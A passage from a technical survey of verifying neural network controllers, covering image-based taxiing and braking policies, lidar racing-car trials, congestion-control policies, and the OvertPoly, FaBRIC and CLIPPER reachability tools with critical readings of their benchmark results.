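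Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, make the verifier's bounds part of the training. They argue that training on counterexamples removes violations at individual states but does not tighten the bounds over whole boxes, so the verifier has to split the region many times. They instead train on boxes that together cover the region of interest. For each box, linear bound propagation gives an upper bound on the violation, and training pushes that bound below zero. If a box still fails, the method cuts it in two along the dimension that reduces the penalty most. The final verification starts from the boxes produced during training.

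This objective has an obvious loophole. If V is large everywhere, hardly any state lies below the threshold ρ, and the conditions hold for a region with almost nothing in it. Shi and colleagues therefore add a term that rewards a large region. Compared with the policies of Yang and colleagues, they report:

| System | Verification time before | Verification time after | Growth of the certified region |
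|---|---|---|---|
| 2D quadrotor, 6 state variables | 1.1 hours | 49 s | 16 times |
| 2D quadrotor with distance sensor, 8 state variables | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 164 times |

The growth figures measure volume, which multiplies across dimensions, so a region 164 times larger in eight dimensions is only about 1.9 times wider in each. Li and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this method, give a speedup of 5 for the 2D quadrotor but don't specify which version they mean.

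Training a policy for verification need not make it worse. Dai and colleagues simulated their 2D quadrotor from 10,000 random starting states, using the original equations. Their neural network policy reached the target from 9,996 of them, including all 8,078 from which an LQR controller succeeded. They attribute part of the advantage to training the network with the thrust limits, which were not considered in the LQR design. The test did not measure how quickly or efficiently the quadrotor flew, or compare the policy with a neural network trained without a certificate.

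## Policies that see through sensors, and trials on real vehicles

Almost all the policies described so far receive the plant's state as a few exact numbers. A policy that steers by camera receives an image instead, so a proof about it has to cover every image the camera could record from every state in the input set.

### An input set without a formula

For a policy that reads the state, an engineer can define the input set as a box, such as "within 10 meters of the runway's centerline and pointing within 10 degrees of its direction". Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, point out that for a policy that reads camera images, the engineer would have to define in pixel values every image that looks like a runway. These images depend on the light, skid marks and much else besides the aircraft's position.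 *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) reports that there is no established way to describe such a set mathematically.

The number of inputs is also a problem. The taxiing policy that Katz and colleagues studied uses images reduced to only 8 by 16 pixels. Splitting the range of each of these 128 pixels in half would already give 3.4 × 10³⁸ cells.

Many researchers avoid the problem by starting from one recorded image and proving that small changes to its pixels cannot alter the output much. This covers noise but not a change in lighting or a shifted centerline dash. Others calculate the sensor's readings from the geometry of the surroundings, which works only in simple environments.

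### A generator in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a neural network that maps the aircraft's state to an image. The aircraft is a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 meters per second with a camera on its right wing. Its state consists of its distance p from the centerline and its heading error θ. The policy's network estimates both from the image, and a fixed rule converts the estimates to a steering angle in degrees:

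φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

An aircraft 5 meters to one side and pointing straight ahead should therefore steer 3.7 degrees back towards the center.

The researchers collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from one 200-meter stretch of runway, with the aircraft up to 11 meters from the centerline and its heading up to 30 degrees off. They used these to train a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks with opposing objectives. The generator turns a state and some random numbers into an image, and the discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from those in the training set. The random numbers, called latent variables, represent whatever the state leaves out. Here there are two, mainly meant to represent how far the aircraft has traveled along the runway, which determines where the centerline dashes appear.

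Most verifiers could not process the first generator's type of network, so Katz and colleagues trained a simpler network, with four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs, to reproduce its images. Joining this network to the policy's network gives a single ReLU network with four inputs (two state variables and two latent variables) and two outputs (the estimates of p and θ). The 128 pixels become an internal layer, so the verifier does not need a description of all runway images.

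The rest of the proof uses Julian and Kochenderfer's cell method, with 128 × 128 cells, each about 17 centimeters by half a degree. The steering angle varies continuously, so for each cell the verifier finds the smallest and largest angle over all permitted latent values, instead of a list of possible actions. Katz and colleagues then followed the transitions between cells forwards from a set of starting states and backwards from the runway's edge.

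The backward calculation proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, provided the heading error is reasonably small. The result was inconclusive near the edges when the aircraft points outwards, probably because it has no time to turn. The forward calculation started from every position on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees. After 16 seconds the reachable set had shrunk to a small region around the centerline and stopped changing, so the aircraft stays there from then on.

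### What the proof assumes about the generator

Both results apply only to images that the generator can produce. To test how well these images represent the training images, Katz and colleagues used the verifier to find the generated image closest to each training image. They defined the generator's recall as the share of training images that have a generated image within a chosen distance. Another simplified generator, which they trained directly against the discriminator, had clearly lower recall. It produced only views from between two dashes, so a proof based on it would not have covered the views the aircraft has as it passes a dash.

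Even when recall is high, the proof covers only the generated images, and the policy might respond differently to a real image that is very close to one of them. The images also come from a simulator and a single stretch of runway, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to later work. They restricted each latent variable to between −0.8 and 0.8, although training used the range from −1 to 1, because the generator often produced defective images near the limits. This excluded 36 percent of the latent values but had little effect on recall.

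The proof is stricter than necessary in one respect, because it lets the latent variables take any permitted values at every step. It therefore also has to cover dashes that jump back and forth in a way no real runway could produce.

### Larger networks, and a car that brakes

The proof calculates the steering range for a whole cell and then combines it with the cell's range of headings, which loses the link between state and control input, as in the shrinking loop. It also rounds the result up to whole cells at every step. Cai, Fan and Bak reduced both errors in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024). They joined the plant's equations to the generator and the policy, so that the verifier bounds the next state directly, and they chained two or three of these steps before rounding. The second change, which they call unrolling, resembles OVERT's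 symbolic steps.

On the taxiing problem, α,β-CROWN failed because its initial loose bounds on the steering angle went past 90 degrees, where the tangent in the plant's equations is infinite. The researchers instead used exact star sets for the network and a linear approximation of the plant with a bound on its error. The region around the centerline in which the aircraft finally stays shrank from 661 cells with the original method to 383 with one joined step and 240 with two. With cells twice as wide in each direction, which left less margin, only the two-step method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. On the original grid, the two-step method took 3,955 hours of machine time, compared with 51 for one step.

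Their other system is a car that has to brake before it hits a stationary vehicle. It tests scale better because the images have 32 by 32 pixels, in grayscale for a convolutional network and in color for one with transformer layers. Both kinds of layer are standard in modern image recognition, and Cai and colleagues describe this as the first reachability analysis of a closed loop that contains them. They divided the state space, which consists of the car's speed and its distance to the obstacle, into 10,000 cells.

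| Policy | Decisions per second | Cells with a crash in simulation | Proved safe, 1 step | Proved safe, 2 steps | Proved safe, 3 steps | Undecided after 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 20 | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| Convolutional | 10 | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| Convolutional | 5 | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |
| Transformer | 10 | 3,517 | 390 | 2,890 | 5,707 | 776 |

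In the first row, the one-step method could not prove any cell safe, even for a car that is almost stationary 60 meters from the obstacle. Each cell is 0.6 meters long, and a car moving at 0.3 meters per second covers only 1.5 centimeters between decisions. That can still take it into the next cell, and the method then counts every position in that cell as possible. Repeated at each step, this rounding extends the car's possible positions all the way to the obstacle. Having the policy make decisions less often makes it brake slightly worse but much easier to verify, because the car moves further between roundings.

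The proofs cover little more than one typical image for each distance. The image generator has four latent variables, which the researchers drew from a standard normal distribution in training but limited to ±0.01 in the proofs. Only about four in a billion random draws fall within those limits. Even with these limits, the three-step analysis took 374 hours of graphics processor time for the convolutional network and about 3,600 hours of machine time for the transformer. Cai and colleagues warn that the time could grow exponentially with more than two state variables.

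### Bounding the estimate instead of the image

A proof can also leave out the images. If the policy estimates the state from each image, the verifier can assume that every estimate is within some distance of the true state and look for the worst errors within that limit. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) did this in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, using a technique from differential game theory.

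Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest unsafe state, with a value of zero or less if x itself is unsafe. For the taxiing aircraft, l is 10 − |p|. Let V(x, t) be the smallest value that l reaches between time t and the time limit T if the estimation errors are as harmful as possible. If V is positive at the start, no permitted series of errors can make the aircraft leave the runway. The calculation runs backwards from V(x, T) = l(x). Written for short time steps, the rule is

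V(x, t) = the smaller of l(x) and the minimum of V(x′, t + Δt) over all permitted errors,

where x′ is the next state. Lin and colleagues solve the continuous-time version, a partial differential equation, on a grid of states.

They applied it to the same taxiing task and nearly the same steering rule. For an aircraft that starts on the centerline, they proved safety for 20 seconds with error limits wide enough to contain 99.68 percent of the errors observed on simulated test images. With limits wide enough to contain 99.7 percent, the original steering rule was no longer safe, but the calculation found safe values for its two constants. Each run took no more than 2 seconds on a graphics processor. The guarantee is pessimistic because it assumes that the worst error within the limits can occur at every moment, but it doesn't hold if even one error is outside the limits, as about one in 300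 test errors was.

In a second case, a lunar rover loses track of its position in the dark. Its position error can grow by 0.1 meters per second in each direction until it switches on its headlights, which uses energy. Lin and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to bound the neural network policy's output under every permitted error. They then used these bounds to calculate how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state.

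They compared their method with NNV in a simplified version with one obstacle. The set of states from which NNV could not exclude a collision was 1.9 times as large as theirs over half a second and 3.2 times as large over 2.5 seconds. Part of the difference comes from NNV enclosing its sets in boxes at every step. The two guarantees are not quite equivalent, because a standard grid solver approximates V without bounding its numerical error. Its grid also grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and both vehicles have only three.

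### A racing car in a hallway

The studies above tested their policies in simulation. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, also used the policies they had analyzed to drive a physical vehicle, the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car. The car drives along hallways joined by right-angle turns and senses its surroundings by lidar, which measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each of up to 1,081 laser rays.

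The sensor in this setting is simple enough to describe exactly, but its model is still hard to analyze. A ray's reading is the perpendicular distance to the wall it hits divided by the cosine of the ray's angle from the perpendicular. For a wall 0.75 meters away, turning a ray from 80 to 81 degrees changes the reading from 4.3 to 4.8 meters, so a small uncertainty in heading causes a large uncertainty in the input. A ray near a corner may also hit either of two walls, and the verifier has to follow both cases.

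The researchers trained the policies with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3, which adjust a network by trial and error to increase its score. The networks have two layers of 64 or 128 tanh units. The car starts within a 20-centimeter range in the middle of the hallway and drives for 7 seconds, long enough to take one turn and get halfway down the next hallway. The property requires the car to stay at least 0.3 meters from every wall.

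Verisig proved this for seven of the twelve policies that use 21 rays. It had to split the starting range into pieces 0.5 or 0.2 centimeters wide, and each piece took 1 to 2.5 hours on average. About a tenth of that time went into analyzing the network, and most of the rest went into analyzing the car and its lidar. With 41 rays, the analysis finished for 98 of 100 pieces with the smaller network. With 61 rays, it did not finish for either network, so a full scan was far more than Verisig could handle.

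Ivanov and colleagues then ran each of the twelve 21-ray policies ten times in a real hallway with the same dimensions, and ten more times after covering most of the reflective surfaces. They counted a run as safe if the car did not hit a wall.

| Policies | Outcome of the proof attempt | Safe runs, reflections covered | Safe runs, hallway unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trained with TD3 | Proved, 0.5 cm pieces | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
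| 2 trained with DDPG | Proved, 0.2 cm pieces | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 1 trained with TD3 | Tool crashed | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 4 trained with DDPG | Not finished | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes to lidar faults. When a ray is reflected away, the sensor detects nothing there, so part of the wall looks like an opening. The sensor model doesn't include reflections, so the proofs do not account for them. Simulations with five rays missing near the turn produced similar crashes. One policy that had been proved safe avoided the walls in only 24 percent of these simulations, and in none of its ten runs in the hallway with the reflective surfaces uncovered. Covering those surfaces removed most of the faults, but not all.

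With the reflective surfaces covered, policies with a proof were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91 percent) and those without one in 45 of 50 (90 percent). These runs show that the model was fairly accurate under those conditions, but not that a proof identified the safer policies, so they support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that verification correlates strongly with safe driving when reflections are rare. The training algorithm made a much larger difference in the unchanged hallway, where policies trained with TD3 were safe in 54 of 60 runs and those trained with DDPG in 22 of 60.

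One remedy is to include missing rays in both the policy's training and the model. Ivanov and colleagues tried the training, but neither algorithm produced a policy that could handle missing rays. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) studies the same car using lidar scans recorded in a real hallway, and treats the reflections as adversarial noise.

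### A policy with no vehicle

Reinforcement learning also produces policies for computer systems, whose inputs are often easier to describe than a camera's. *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, by Kazak, Barrett and colleagues, began a line of work on verifying these policies. That work led to whiRL, a tool that Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) applied in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* to internet congestion control, video streaming and the scheduling of computing jobs. They chose such systems because experts select a few meaningful inputs for them, so the networks can be small and the requirements precise.

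Their running example is Aurora, which sets how fast a computer sends data. Sending too fast congests the network and loses data, while sending too slowly wastes capacity. Aurora's 30 inputs are three statistics about delays and losses for each of its last ten decisions. It has one hidden layer of 48 ReLUs. A positive output raises the sending rate, and a negative one lowers it.

whiRL needs no equations for the internet. After each decision, the ten sets of statistics move along by one: the oldest drops out and a new one enters, which may take any value that the property's conditions allow. The original tool searched for violations within a limited number of decisions, so it could not prove anything about longer runs. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added k-induction, which removes this limit. To prove that Aurora eventually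 raises its rate in excellent conditions, the verifier looks for k consecutive decisions, starting from any history, in which it does not. If no such sequence exists, Aurora must raise its rate at least once in every k decisions for as long as the conditions last.

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| In excellent conditions, the rate eventually rises | Proved with k = 2, in a few seconds |
| In poor conditions, the rate eventually falls | Proved with k = 5, in about 4.5 hours |
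| In excellent conditions, the rate never falls | False, but the tool can bound the size of the fall |

The first and third results are compatible because Aurora can lower its rate at one decision and raise it at the next. The first requirement is weak, since an increase of any size satisfies it. The proofs do not establish that Aurora prevents congestion, because that depends on how the network responds, and they assume that conditions stay excellent or poor whatever Aurora does.

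Amir and colleagues also trained several copies of Aurora to about the same average score and searched for poor conditions in which each fails to slow down. Some copies failed only when the highest recent ratio of data sent to data received was at least twice the lowest, while for others the absolute size of the ratios mattered. So policies that score equally well in training can behave quite differently elsewhere. This matters for Aurora because it was trained with a single sender, receiver and link, mostly with little congestion. *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (2023) and *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) study how policies behave outside their training conditions. The 2023 paper trained more than 100 Aurora policies to do so.

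## OVERT's successors, 2024 to 2026

OVERT requires its user to choose the symbolic steps, its integer programs can run for hours, and it only works forwards from the initial set. Since 2024, OVERT's first author, Chelsea Sidrane, and a group at Stanford University have worked on each of these limits. The group's latest tool, CLIPPER, does not use integer programs. It verified a cruise control problem in half a second, compared with 111 seconds for the original OVERT program.

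### Choosing the symbolic steps automatically

Sidrane and Tumova automated the choice of intervals in TTT. The user gives the algorithm a time budget instead of a list of intervals, and it works in two phases:

1. In the search phase, it computes a symbolic set for step 1, then for step 2, and so on, always starting from the initial set. After each one, it estimates the time for a problem one step longer and the time it would then need to finish the horizon.
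2. When the budget no longer covers a longer problem, the algorithm enters the jump phase. It moves ahead by the longest interval it has reached, and each jump starts from the set where the last one ended.

Suppose the horizon is 15 steps and the search stops at an interval of 4. By then the algorithm has computed symbolic sets for steps 1 to 4, and it next jumps to steps 8, 12 and 15. Its symbolic problems contain 21 copies of the loop in total. Computing all 15 sets directly from the initial set would take 120 copies.

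The search phase uses much of the budget on the first few steps because an early error grows over all the later steps. With an unlimited budget, the algorithm stays in this phase and computes every set symbolically.

The time estimate assumes that a problem with twice as many steps takes twice as long to solve, but the time can grow exponentially. The algorithm therefore also sets a time limit for the solver and starts jumping if the solver reaches it.

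Sidrane and Tumova tested the algorithm on four of OVERT's problems: the smaller pendulum policy, the smallest TORA policy and two of the car policies. Its sets were about as tight as those from the hand-picked intervals and took 20 to 70 percent less time to compute. A larger budget usually gave tighter sets. The comparison leaves out the time a person needs to find good intervals, so the practical saving is probably larger. But the tests did not include the TORA problem that took OVERT 18 hours, where a good choice of intervals would matter most.

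### Enclosing a product in one piece

OVERT turns every product into logarithms and an exponential, each with its own constraints. This keeps the bounds tight but makes the solver do a lot of computation. Akinwande and colleagues developed OvertPoly, which bounds the whole product at once. They call the original program OVERTVerify, to distinguish it from OVERT's method for bounding curves, which OvertPoly still uses.

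The unicycle, for example, moves forward at a rate v cos θ, where v is its speed and θ its heading. OvertPoly lays a grid over the possible pairs of θ and v, and stores a lower and an upper value at every grid point. It then cuts each rectangular cell along a diagonal into two triangles and interpolates between their corners. This gives one faceted surface below the function and one above it, and the space between them is the polyhedral enclosure. The definition requires the enclosure to contain the function whichever diagonal the cut follows. With more than two variables, OvertPoly uses simplices, the higher-dimensional counterparts of triangles.

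OvertPoly builds the values at the grid points from the parts of the formula:

- For a function of one variable, such as cos θ, it uses OVERT's secants and tangents.
- For a sum, it adds the lower values of the two parts at each grid point, and likewise the upper values.
- For a product, it finds the range of each factor over a cell and multiplies the ranges. Each grid point then takes the weakest bound from the cells that touch it.

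The rule for products can be very loose. If p is between 1 and 2, q is between 0 and 1, and the grid has a single cell, the product of the ranges runs from 0 to 2, so every corner gets the bounds 0 and 2. In the middle of the cell, where p = 1.5 and q = 0.5, the true product is 0.75, but the enclosure allows anything from 0 to 2.

For a product of two variables, OvertPoly can use a tighter set of bounds called a McCormick envelope. It relies on the fact that p − 1, 2 − p, q and 1 − q are never negative. Multiplying them in pairs and rearranging gives

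pq ≥ q

pq ≥ p + 2q − 2

pq ≤ 2q

pq ≤ p + q − 1

In the middle of the cell, these inequalities limit the product to between 0.5 and 1. Over five steps of the unicycle, they reduced the volume of the final set by 56 percent and raised the running time from 20 to 24 seconds.

To pass an enclosure to the solver, OvertPoly writes the state as a weighted average of grid points. For example, the point (1.5, 0.25) is the average of (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 1) with weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The function's value must lie between the averages of the lower and upper values stored at those points, taken with the same weights. One zero-or-one variable per triangle ensures that only the corners of a single triangle can have nonzero weights.

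OvertPoly also records which equations depend on which variables and gives the solver only the parts of the plant that matter for the bound it is computing. In the cruise control problem, each equation involves two or three of the six state variables. Without this step, the analysis took 186 seconds instead of 12.

OvertPoly covers formulas that add, subtract, multiply or divide functions of one variable. Sidrane and colleagues illustrated OVERT with sin(x² + y − log z), which OvertPoly does not cover as written because the sine acts on three variables. Like OVERTVerify in its tested form, OvertPoly requires a ReLU policy.

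### Faster, but looser than OVERT

Akinwande and colleagues compared OvertPoly with OVERTVerify and a discrete-time version of CORA on four of the yearly comparison's benchmarks:

| Benchmark | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | CORA | Volume of OvertPoly's final set relative to OVERTVerify's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 1.1 s | 0.7 s | 0.7 s | 1.005 |
| Cruise control | 12 s | 111 s | 5 s | 1.02 |
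| TORA | 562 s | 984 s | Not proved | 1.03 |
| Unicycle | 3,941 s | 16,348 s | Crashed | 1.6 |

The article's conclusion claims that its method is faster and more precise than existing tools. The results support the precision claim only against CORA, because OVERTVerify produced a tighter set than the article's method every time.

One test on a version of the attitude control benchmark increased the number of symbolic steps from 1 to 20. OVERTVerify passed three hours at the third step, while OvertPoly was still under three hours at the twentieth. But by then OVERTVerify's sets were several orders of magnitude smaller, and therefore more precise.

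Another experiment suggests that verification time can depend more on a policy's weights than on the choice of algorithm, so the time for one network is a poor guide to the time for another of the same size. Akinwande and colleagues trained new TORA policies to imitate model predictive control, a method that plans ahead by repeated optimization. One had the same layout as the benchmark's policy, with three layers of 100 ReLUs. OvertPoly verified it in 2 seconds, compared with 562 for the benchmark's policy, and OVERTVerify was about as fast. Both tools took about 3 seconds on a policy with twice as many ReLUs per layer.

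### Which states lead to the goal?

In a long forward analysis, error builds up over many steps before the computed sets reach the goal or the unsafe set. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) shortens the forward analysis by working backwards over the last few steps.

Backward analysis needs two definitions if disturbances can affect the plant. Suppose the shrinking loop becomes x′ = 0.5x + e, where the disturbance e is between −0.1 and 0.1, and the target set is [−0.5, 0.5]. The loop enters the target in one step for every disturbance if x is between −0.8 and 0.8, and for at least one disturbance if x is between −1.2 and 1.2.

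If the target is a goal, the proof requires the set of states that are guaranteed to reach it, and any approximation must lie inside that set. An estimate of ±0.7 would be sound, but ±0.9 would include states from which a disturbance can make the loop miss the goal. If the target is unsafe, the proof requires the set of all states that may reach it, and any approximation must contain that set. Here ±1.3 would be sound, but ±1.1 would leave out some states that may reach the target.

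FaBRIC can then combine the forward and backward sets. If the loop starts in [−1.4, 1.4], one forward step gives [−0.8, 0.8], which is exactly the set of states that must enter the goal one step later. This proves that every trajectory is in the goal after two steps. To prove that the loop avoids an unsafe set, FaBRIC checks that no forward set touches it and that the last forward set does not touch any of the backward sets.

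### Large sets for danger, small sets for goals

FaBRIC computes the large sets with an algorithm called DRiPy. The solver minimizes and maximizes each state variable, subject to the condition that the next state lies in the target, and these bounds form a box. OvertPoly can only enclose the plant over a known region, which at the start is the whole operating range, so the first enclosure is loose. DRiPy encloses the plant again over the smaller box, solves for new bounds, and repeats until the volume stops shrinking noticeably. Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei had used this idea for linear plants in 2023.

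For five backward steps with the medium-sized policies, Akinwande and colleagues report these times and volumes:

| Problem | HyBReach-MILP, an earlier tool | DRiPy, one pass | DRiPy, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 1.1 s, volume 0.14 | 2.6 s, 0.16 | 5.2 s, 0.04 |
| Unicycle | 4,981 s, 1,700 | 55 s, 151 | 125 s, 42 |
| Attitude control | 1,903 s, 373,000 | 91 s, 25,700 | 1,060 s, 125 |

HyBReach-MILP often hit the 900-second limit on each solver call, which made its sets looser. On attitude control, the researchers also gave it coarser bounds on the plant because it would otherwise have timed out. The large differences in volume therefore depend partly on the time limit.

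The small sets are harder to obtain, because relaxing the constraints always makes a set larger. In 2025, Sidrane and Tumova published BURNS, a method for computing small sets for nonlinear plants. Akinwande and colleagues instead propose a candidate box inside the large set and check it with a forward analysis. If every state in the box provably enters the target, the box is sound, however the algorithm found it. They tried three ways to find candidates:

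- SHARP shrinks the large box towards its center until the check succeeds.
- CRISP tests sample points from the large box, keeps those that lead into the target, and fits the largest possible box between them.
- CLEAN keeps the sample points that miss the target and looks for the largest box that contains none of them.

CRISP found the largest certified box in most tests. On TORA with the medium policy, BURNS found a set about 1.7 times as large as CRISP's, but took 33 seconds compared with CRISP's 9. On the unicycle, BURNS found no set with nonzero volume, and on attitude control it could not find enough usable points even with up to 50 million samples. These failures are weak evidence against BURNS, since Akinwande and colleagues wrote their own version of it from the published description.

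### Does meeting in the middle save time?

For the full strategy, the researchers assigned most of the steps to the forward analysis: 15 of 20 for TORA, 47 of 50 for the unicycle and 8 of 10 for attitude control. They compared it with OvertPoly's forward analysis alone. The times for the medium-sized policies, in seconds, were:

| Problem | Forward only | FaBRIC, goal | FaBRIC, unsafe set | FaBRIC, both |
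|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 2.2 | 10.1 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Unicycle | 1,158 | 261 | 260 | 521 |
| Attitude control | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 | 10,808 |

The last column matters for a reach-avoid property, because one forward run checks both the reach and avoid conditions, while FaBRIC needs a separate run for each. With both runs counted, FaBRIC was 2.2 times as fast on the medium unicycle policy and 3.7 times as fast on the largest one, but slower on the other two problems.

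The unicycle result is surprising, since moving only 3 of 50 steps to the backward analysis removed more than three quarters of the time for each property. OvertPoly's published forward analysis divides the 50 steps into five symbolic problems of 10 steps each. FaBRIC solves four 10-step problems and one 7-step problem forward, and analyzes the other 3 steps backward. If the first four problems take equally long in both, the last 10-step problem must account for most of the forward-only time. The reported results therefore do not rule out that a forward analysis would be just as fast if it divided its last 10 steps into 7 and 3.

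### Replacing the integer program with linear bounds

Tools such as α,β-CROWN avoid integer programs by passing linear bounds through a network and splitting the problem where the bounds are too loose. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande et al.) extends this approach to OvertPoly's enclosures.

Linear bound propagation needs one linear function above each nonlinear operation and one below it. An enclosure has many facets, so it must be simplified first. For the upper bound, the RAIL interface chooses a slope and raises a plane with that slope until it is above the surface at every grid point. Because the surface is flat between grid points, the plane is then above all of it. For the lower bound, RAIL lowers a plane in the same way.

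The function x² on [−1, 2] from the OVERT section shows how much precision this loses. With a breakpoint at 0.5, OVERT's upper bound passes through the heights 1, 0.25 and 4. A line with slope 1 must be at least x + 2 to lie on or above all three points. At x = 0.5 this line gives 2.5, while OVERT's bound gives 0.25. Splitting the range at 0.5 allows a separate line in each half, and the best lines are OVERT's two secants. RAIL is therefore less precise than OVERT at first, and recovers the lost precision only where the verifier splits the range.

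Every slope gives a valid bound, so the verifier can adjust the slopes by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does for ReLUs. The problem no longer contains binary variables, and the policy can use sigmoid or tanh units as well as ReLUs.

The verification algorithm, CLIPPER, treats several time steps of plant and policy as one network and applies branch-and-bound to it. Whenever the bounds are too loose, it makes the split estimated to tighten them most.

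A split can fix a ReLU as active or inactive, or it can divide the range of a state variable, even at an intermediate step. For example, CLIPPER could consider trajectories whose speed at step 10 is at most 1 separately from those whose speed is at least 1. Every trajectory belongs to at least one of these cases, so proving the property for both proves it for all trajectories. Each case has a narrower range of speeds at step 10, which tightens the enclosures of all later steps.

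CLIPPER normally computes reachable sets one step at a time and switches to bounds over several steps where the resulting boxes are too loose to prove the property.

The researchers ran two experiments to measure what these choices contribute. In the first, they bounded the unicycle's product v cos θ both in one piece and operation by operation, as an ordinary network verifier would. Bounding it in one piece took 12 seconds instead of 88, but the resulting set was 3.3 times as large. In the second, they compared splitting at intermediate steps with splitting only the initial set. With the same number of cases, the intermediate splits gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller and took 15 to 25 percent longer.

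CLIPPER split no ReLUs in the published tests. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to the small policies in the benchmarks, where most of the error comes from the plant. In the first pass over the unicycle, only 7 of the policy's 500 ReLUs could be either active or inactive. The tests therefore support CLIPPER for splitting the plant, but they do not show how well it chooses between splitting the plant and splitting the policy.

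### The 2025 benchmarks in discrete time

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 comparison, after converting the plants to discrete time with Euler's method, which assumes that the state changes at a constant rate during each step. A cross means that the tool failed or its sets were too loose, and a dash means that it does not support the problem. Times are in seconds.

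| Problem | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | immrax | CROWN-Reach | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 12 | 111 | 10 | × | 60 |
| TORA 1 | 0.7 | 562 | 984 | 6.1 | × | 2.0 |
| TORA 2 (false) | 0.3 | – | – | 12.7 | 0.8 | 17.3 |
| TORA 3 (false) | 0.1 | – | – | 8.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Unicycle | 79 | 3,941 | 16,348 | × | × | 13 |
| Single pendulum (false) | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
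| Airplane (false) | 15 | – | – | 61 | × | × |
| Attitude control | 3.5 | – | – | 20 | 2.4 | × |
| Quadrotor | × | – | – | × | × | × |
| Docking | × | – | – | × | × | × |
| Navigation, standard policy | 865 | – | – | × | × | 265 |
| Navigation, robust policy | 106 | – | – | × | × | 7.4 |

By the researchers' count, CLIPPER solved ten problems, CORA eight, immrax seven, and OvertPoly, OVERTVerify and CROWN-Reach four each. But four of the properties are false, and for those "solved" only means that the tool finished computing its sets. Of the eight properties the researchers treat as true, CLIPPER proved six and CORA five. OvertPoly, OVERTVerify and immrax proved three each, and CROWN-Reach proved one.

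Progress since OVERT is much clearer. CLIPPER was faster than OVERTVerify on all four problems that both support, and about 200 times faster on the unicycle and cruise control problems. Some of the speedup comes from hardware, because CLIPPER runs on a graphics processor and OVERTVerify's integer programs do not. CLIPPER also handles the eight problems that the older tools cannot. Seven of these have policies with sigmoid or tanh units. In the eighth, the airplane problem, the ReLU policy and twelve state variables make the integer program too large.

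CORA produced the tightest final set on six problems, CLIPPER on two, and immrax and CROWN-Reach on one each. CLIPPER reports its sets as boxes, which fit poorly when the plant rotates the sets. Akinwande and colleagues think this is why CORA was faster on the unicycle and on both navigation problems.

### How fair was the comparison?

The researchers ran every tool themselves, and most of the competitors were not built for this test. CROWN-Reach has no discrete-time mode, so they changed its source code. In the yearly continuous-time comparison, it had proved the cruise control, unicycle, quadrotor and navigation properties, but it failed to prove any of them here. CORA has a discrete-time mode, but it too had verified the quadrotor and attitude control in continuous time. The results are therefore weak evidence of how CLIPPER would compare with either tool on the problems their developers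 tuned them for.

Akinwande and colleagues checked their settings against those in each tool's own competition scripts. They had used a single default configuration for CORA, so they reran it with settings specific to each benchmark. This tightened its sets but did not change which problems it solved. In this newer test, CORA solved TORA 1 and the unicycle, both of which it had failed in the OvertPoly article, possibly because the newer test used CORA's automatic splitting of the initial set.

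The table also omits α,β-CROWN applied to the plant and policy as one function, which would be a natural competitor in discrete time.

### What Euler's method does to the problems

Several tools had proved that three of the four false properties, those for TORA 2, TORA 3 and the single pendulum, hold in continuous time. In continuous time, TORA's cart swings back and forth on its spring, so the point (x₁, x₂) circles the origin at a nearly constant distance. An Euler step of 0.5 seconds instead multiplies this distance by 1.118, and the motor can change it by at most 0.05. From the second step on, the point is at least 0.97 from the origin and moving outwards, while the goal region extends no further than 0.93. No policy could reach the goal in this version of the problem, so the result is not evidence against the two policies.

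The same calculation casts doubt on the 1-second step that the article's appendix gives for TORA 1, where all four state variables must stay between −2 and 2 for 20 steps. With that step, a cart starting in the middle of the initial set would pass −2 at the third step whatever the motor did, so no sound tool could prove the property. The OvertPoly article gives a step of 0.1 seconds for the same initial set and limits, and reports the same running times for OvertPoly and OVERTVerify. The proofs of TORA 1 therefore probably cover 2 seconds, not the 20 seconds of the original benchmark.

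### A second attempt at the braking car

The benchmark policies are small, so Akinwande and colleagues also tried CLIPPER on the camera-based braking system that Cai, Fan and Bak had studied. For the convolutional policy that makes 20 decisions per second, the earlier analysis had left 3,868 of 10,000 cells undecided. The new analysis proved 1,116 of these safe and left the other 2,752 undecided.

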